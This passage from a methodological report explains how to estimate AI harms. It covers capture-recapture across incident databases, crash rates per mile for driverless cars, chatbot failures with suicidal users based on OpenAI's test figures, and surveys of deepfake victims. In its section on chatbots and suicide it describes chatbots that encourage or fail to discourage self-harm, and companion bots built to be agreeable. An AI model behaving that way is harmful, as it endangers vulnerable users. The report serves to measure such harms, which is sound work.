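The percentages add up to more than 100 because some incidents had several sources. Zens and Sigman did not assume the lists were independent, since a newspaper may repeat a coast guard's press release. Their model sorted incidents into hidden groups with different chances of being reported, and they let those chances depend on the year and the number of deaths. They also tried dividing the sources into three lists and into five, because some classifications were a matter of judgement.

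The estimated number of fatal incidents was between 2,170 and 2,952, so the project had recorded 53% to 72% of them. The estimate for deaths was 31,922 to 41,413, of which the project had recorded 62% to 81%. Larger shipwrecks were more likely to be reported, so multiplying the number of missing incidents by the average death toll of the recorded ones could overestimate the missing deaths.

AIID could be studied in a similar way, because its editors attach several reports to one incident. A researcher could sort those reports into news articles, court documents, regulators' records and company statements, then count how often different types of source cover the same incident. This would be more informative than comparing AIID with another collection of news stories.

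The missing labels would be a problem. If the Missing Migrants Project lists only a UN report for a shipwreck, newspapers may have covered it too. Zens and Sigman had to assume that the project's searches were close to comprehensive for each type of source. That assumption would be harder to defend for AIID, which relies heavily on volunteers who submit whatever they happen to read. An editor who has three good news articles about an incident may never look for the court file.

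Zens and Sigman also note that they estimate only the incidents missing from this database, among the deaths it is meant to record. An equivalent study of AIID could estimate what AIID misses among the kinds of incident its sources can detect, but not all the harm caused by AI.

### Where the method has a better chance

Capture-recapture is more promising for a single, clearly defined harm that several institutions learn about in different ways. Here are some possibilities:

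| Harm | Possible lists | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in automated-driving crashes | Company reports to regulators, police reports, insurance claims | Police and insurers may not know that the system was on |
| Wrongful arrests after a false face-recognition match | Police search records, defence lawyers' files, lawsuits | Police may not tell the person about the match |
| False AI-generated citations in court filings | Judges' orders, complaints by opposing lawyers, independent checks | Judges may learn of a false citation from the opposing lawyer |
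| Workplace injuries caused by robots | Employers' injury records, compensation claims, hospital records | Records may not identify the robot's role |

Automated-driving crashes are probably the best candidate in the United States, because companies already have to report them. Suppose that, in one city, companies report 450 injury crashes and police record 400, with 360 on both lists. The formula gives a total of 500, including ten crashes on neither list. If the odds ratio were 2, there would be 20 unseen crashes and a total of 510. Wrongly assuming that the lists are independent would make the estimate only 2% too low, because the two lists together contain nearly all the crashes.

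Insurance claims could be a useful third list, but only if insurers don't just learn about crashes from police reports. A pedestrian with a minor injury who walks away without telling anyone could still be missing from all three lists. Restricting the count to crashes that sent someone to hospital would help, because more people have a reason to record those.

Wrongful arrests are harder to count. Someone police release after an hour might never learn why they were a suspect, while someone who spends a week in jail is much more likely to get a lawyer and sue. Researchers would need to estimate these groups separately. They would also need to wait before estimating the total for a recent year, because a case can take years to reach a database, as Kimberlee Williams's did.

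Counting false citations may not require capture-recapture. Court filings are often public, and a researcher can check whether a cited case exists. If she randomly sampled 1,000 of a court's 100,000 filings and found eight with invented cases, she could estimate that about 800 of the court's filings had them. The estimate would have some sampling error, but it would not depend on judges and lawyers noticing the citations independently. Proving that AI had invented the cases would take further evidence.

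Workplace injuries show why the lists must count the same thing. In one incident from Allmendinger and colleagues' data, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. An incident database would have one entry, while a compensation system could have up to 24 claims. A researcher could match either injured workers or accidents across the two lists, but the overlap would be meaningless if she counted accidents in one and workers in the other.

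### Conditions for publishing an estimate

A researcher should choose the harm, the period and the unit of counting before matching entries, then remove from every list any entries that don't qualify. She should also find out how each list got its cases. If one database copied entries from another, she would need to remove those its staff didn't also find independently, or choose a different list.

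Databases can help by keeping a record of which incidents also appear in other databases. Jiao and colleagues exclude duplicates from their total for each database, so the totals don't show how many child-related incidents appeared in two databases. But *The Agent Incident Registry* comes with a record of which candidates its compilers merged, so others can check those decisions.

The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM, and is preparing to accept public submissions. These could become useful separate lists for capture-recapture if AIM records every source through which it learned of an incident. If it keeps only the first source, researchers will have a larger database but no new overlap between lists to study.

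Researchers who use a cautious matching rule should check a sample of rejected pairs as well as accepted ones. If 100 accepted matches are all correct, they still don't know how many true matches the rule missed. Checking rejected pairs matters most for incidents that later led to lawsuits.

Researchers should give the estimate as a range that covers several plausible levels of dependence between the lists and accounts for matching errors. The same sentence should state which harms could not have entered any list. For example, a researcher might write that there were "between 500 and 540 crashes that sent someone to hospital, excluding crashes that nobody reported to a company, the police or an insurer".

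Sometimes it is right to publish no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues don't give one when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts can't agree on a range.

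## From counts to rates: surveys, company data and exposure

Even a complete count of AI harms could not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because the count also rises when people use AI more. To find out, researchers have to divide the number of harms by exposure.

Driverless cars show how much this can matter. Companies reported 537 crashes to the US road-safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, nearly twice as many. But Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second:

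537 / 57 ≈ 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024

1,021 / 187 ≈ 5.5 crashes per million miles in 2025

The count almost doubled while the risk per mile fell by about 42%.

The mileage is the less reliable part of this calculation. An industry association publishes running totals at irregular intervals, and Waymo announces milestones such as its 200 millionth mile. To get a figure for 2025, the researchers scaled up Waymo's mileage using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The lower share would give a rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles and the higher one about 7.5, so the rate fell in either case.

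The June 2025 exemption for minor driverless crashes probably also lowered the second count, but we can't tell by how much. To explain the whole fall, it would have had to remove about 740 crashes from the count in roughly half a year, or about 270 if the cars drove as little as the higher Waymo share implies.

A researcher also can't tell from a falling rate whether the cars do more good than harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that this would require subtracting the crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips.

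### Chatbots and people who mention suicide

The same researchers' study of chatbots and self-harm had much less to work with. They began by fixing the question in four parts:

| Part | In this study |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between people in the US and AI chatbots |
| Opportunity for harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Harmful event | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
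| Period | A calendar year, first 2024 and then 2025 |

This wording counts conversations instead of people and includes bad answers that users ignored, so the result is a count of chatbot failures rather than injuries or deaths.

The incident databases had only a handful of individual cases, mostly ones where someone died or was seriously harmed and a journalist or lawyer found out about the chats.

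Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimate from company and usage data:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. About 18% of them were in the United States. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60%. Together these figures suggest that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million.
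3. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to every chatbot and both years, and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that chatbots failed in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, after the launch of GPT-5, and in 8% from October, after an update. That gives 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

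Failures grew by a factor of 4 / 2.4 ≈ 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 3. Harm per conversation therefore fell to

1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56

of its earlier level, or from 60% to 33%. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, though its answer of 0.55 is nearly right.)

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while each use becomes less harmful. They also ran a simulation in which their harm estimates could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The resulting probabilities were 59% for "mitigating", 10% for "escalating" (exposure and harm per use both rise) and 32% for "unclassifiable". The evidence modestly favours an improvement.

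The annual totals, which rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, do not show that failed conversations fell sharply in the second half of 2025. The same inputs imply roughly 135,000 failed conversations in January 2024, about 650,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 in December 2025. If those figures are right, there were slightly fewer failed conversations in the last month than in the first, even though chatbots had seven times as many users.

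### How far the result depends on OpenAI

The exposure estimate is the number of users multiplied by 0.15%, and the harm estimate is that product multiplied by the failure rate. When the researchers divided the harm estimate by the exposure estimate, the user numbers and the 0.15% cancelled out, leaving an average of the three failure rates weighted by how much people used chatbots in each period. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests.

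OpenAI made those tests hard by choosing examples that were likely to produce bad answers, because a test that its models nearly always passed would not help it improve them. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the true number of failed conversations could be far below 4 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, there would have been 240,000 failures in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025.

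In that case, the relative fall would still be 0.56 only if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same factor. OpenAI's own results make this doubtful. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from the older GPT-4o, but the rates in the case study fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%.

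Other chatbots may not have improved at the same pace either. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, may behave very differently from ChatGPT because their designers built them to be agreeable.

The following table tests both doubts. The second row assumes that ChatGPT accounted for two-thirds of all use in 2025 and that the other chatbots kept failing 60% of the time. The third assumes that nothing improved until October and that the rate then fell by 52%, as the clinicians' comparison suggests.

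| Assumption | Failure rate in 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | 0.56 |
| Only ChatGPT improved | 42% | 0.70 |
| Smaller, later improvement for all chatbots | 49% | 0.82 |
| Smaller, later improvement, and only for ChatGPT | 53% | 0.88 |

The rate falls in every row, so the direction of the change seems fairly reliable, but its size is uncertain. In the last row, chatbots improved by only about an eighth, and there would have been more than 6 million failed conversations.

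The totals depend on the 0.15% figure, which could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the study's question covers anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts, probably a larger group. It could be too high because OpenAI says its detection system has to accept some false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users really have such a conversation. If the system catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, it flags about 1,500 people, or 0.15%, two-fifths of them wrongly. OpenAI may correct for this before publishing, but small changes in how it measures something so rare can alter the result considerably.

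### Correcting for delay and media attention

Abraham and colleagues tried a different approach, borrowed from public health. Epidemiologists often track outbreaks through late and incomplete reports, and they have developed ways to adjust for the delays and gaps.

One adjustment corrects for reporting delay. A database always undercounts recent months because many of their incidents have yet to be added. If 40% of incidents are usually added within three months, and the database has 20 from the latest quarter, the eventual total is probably about 50. Abraham and colleagues found that the average delay for driverless-car incidents in AIID was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day.

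The researchers then adjusted for exposure and media attention. For driverless cars, they measured exposure by the miles that companies reported to California. Nobody measures how many deepfakes people make, so they counted the "stars", a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how much of the rise in incidents was due to greater public interest.

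AIID's raw count of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the study. This is suggestive at best. GitHub data can miss people who pay for apps that "undress" photographs. People also search for deepfakes more when there are more of them, so adjusting for attention can remove part of the real increase. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk itself.

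Driverless cars allowed a better test, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. Between January 2019 and February 2025, AIID had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22. The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", first using AIID and then using the state's data. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. No statistical adjustment could recover collisions that had never been in the news. Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should judge the phase themselves, using AIID alongside what they know about the industry.

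### When harms become routine

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead contributor works for an AI insurance company, suggests that journalists' fading interest in routine incidents reduces reports more than growing public attention to AI increases them.

That makes its own estimate of AI's safety record hard to interpret. The estimate compares an index of incidents, built from AIID entries, lawsuits and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the use index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

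The ratio still fell sharply when the researchers left out any single data source. But leaving out sources one at a time can't correct a bias that several of them share. If the share of incidents that became public had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen by 80% without AI becoming any safer. If the share had halved, the real fall would have been about 60%. A drop to a fifth in two years seems unlikely, so AI use probably did become safer on average. However, the index also counts harms that companies prevented, for example by banning accounts.

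The choice of denominator also makes a large difference. AIID incidents per dollar that businesses spent on AI models fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, because spending grew 25-fold. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Neither rate is obviously the right measure. Spending can rise without more exposure if businesses pay more for the same amount of AI, and a company that improves its monitoring will find more violations even if users behave as before.

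### Asking the people affected

The simplest way to count harms that never reach the news or a regulator is often to ask people about them. Criminologists learned this from surveys of crime victims. Police statistics leave out crimes that nobody reports, so since the early 1970s the United States has asked a large random sample of households about crimes against them, including those they did not report. In recent years, the survey has found that victims tell the police about fewer than half of violent crimes. It can't count murders or killings by police, because the victims can't answer.

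Interviewers in such surveys describe events in plain words, because people don't always think of what happened to them as a crime. Victims of sexual deepfakes don't always see it that way either. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites a Spanish study in which one in five young people said someone had used AI to create naked images of them before they turned 18. Very few called it abusive or illegal. A survey that asked only whether they had suffered "abuse" would have missed most of them.

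*AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful recent surveys, which covered 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4% said that someone had shared sexual images of them without their consent, and 26% of that group, or 1.7% of all respondents, said AI was involved.

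The 26% is based on only about 120 victims, so the margin of error runs from 17% to 35%. The researchers recorded a "no" for anyone who didn't know whether AI was involved, which probably makes the estimate too low. The question also left out fake images that someone made but never shared.

AI does not seem to have raised the overall level of this kind of abuse in Australia. A 2021 survey with the same question found that 7.6% of young people had experienced it. The small fall since then may only reflect differences between the samples, but it could also mean that some offenders have switched to AI from other methods. Researchers could not detect such a switch from an incident database that lists only AI cases.

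In a much larger estimate, UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, calculated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been the subject of sexual deepfakes in the past year, according to UN News' *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (2026). The figure is an extrapolation, not a count of complaints. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* explains that it comes from nationally representative household surveys of internet users aged 12 to 17.

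### Why surveys disagree

Two surveys of American teenagers gave results that are hard to reconcile. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) surveyed 557 people aged 13 to 17 in January 2025, and 36.3% of them said someone had created a sexualised AI image of them without their consent.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,314 teenagers of the same ages that autumn. Fowler reports in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* that 44% had seen sexualised AI images. About a quarter of those teenagers said the images showed them or someone they knew. That is about 11% of everyone surveyed, including those who had seen only images of other people they knew. Some victims may never have seen the images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

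Steel's sample is a likelier explanation. Of 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, which described the subject and included the questions, only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Parents who already knew about a problem may have been more willing to agree. In the most extreme case, if none of the children whose parents refused were victims, the true figure would be about 4%. Matching the sample to the population by age, sex and region can't correct this, because the teenagers who took part may still differ from those who didn't.

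The Australian survey has a milder version of the same weakness. Its organisers sent 39,196 invitations to get 1,894 usable responses, though many people may have ignored the invitation without knowing what it was about. Teenagers may also hide things. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* reports that the researcher who led its survey thinks the results may understate the problem for that reason.

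A questionnaire that anyone can answer is even less suitable for estimating a rate. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users and people who knew them. The accounts can show what kinds of harm occur and how they develop, but not what share of chatbot users are harmed, because users without problems had no reason to respond.

Surveys are also poor at measuring rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a survey of 2,000 users will probably include nobody who was harmed. But if 0.5% of respondents misread the question and tick "yes", the survey will produce ten false cases, and the estimated rate will be about 50 times too high.

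Fraud is also hard to measure because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. A woman who sent money to a caller who sounded like her grandson may not know whether the voice was an AI clone or a person imitating him. Exposure is unknown too, because criminals don't report how many calls they make. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the trend in deepfake scams and concluded that they couldn't do so with the available data.

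### Auditing company records

Companies hold the best records of what chatbots say to people, and outsiders have to trust their summaries. OpenAI decides which conversations count as a sign of suicidal intent, which answers count as failures and which results to publish. For real conversations, its 2025 post gives only the percentage by which failures fell, not how often they occurred.

Even the percentage depends on the measure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has further test results for the August and October versions of GPT-5, which can be set beside those in the post:

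| Measure | Failures in August version | Failures in October version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Test on self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Test of over 1,000 hard conversations on suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| OpenAI's estimate for real use | Not published | Not published | 65% |

All four show an improvement, and nothing suggests that OpenAI invented any of it. An independent auditor could find the missing numbers by reading a sample of real conversations.

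The auditor would need to check the conversations that OpenAI's software did not flag as well as those it did. Suppose it flags 1,500 out of a million. She reads 300 of these and agrees with 60%, which suggests 900 real cases. She then reads 2,000 of the unflagged conversations and finds none. By a standard rule of thumb, the true share among the unflagged could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That would add about 1,500 cases, so the total could be anywhere from 900 to 2,400. Reading more of the conversations that the software almost flagged would narrow this range with less work than reading thousands more at random.

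Clinicians would also have to agree on how to rate what they read. When OpenAI's experts rated the same answers, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* acknowledges that a warning sign may emerge only over many messages, so an auditor who saw single messages could miss a gradual decline that was obvious from the whole conversation.

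Access is the main obstacle, because these are some of the most private messages people write and few users would expect a stranger to read them. Auditors could work on the company's computers, see conversations with names removed and take away only totals, although a long conversation can still identify someone. The company would also have to let the auditors draw the sample, because an audit of conversations chosen by its staff would add little to the company's own report.

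A log can't show what the user did after closing the chat. A company could learn this by inviting a random sample of users to take a confidential survey run by outside researchers. The survey would help connect the failure rate with actual harm, but it would miss users who died or didn't want to answer.

Figures from different years are comparable only if they use the same definition. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods are still changing. To make them comparable, an auditor could apply the new definition to a stored sample of older conversations, but the company would then have to keep sensitive chats that it might otherwise delete.
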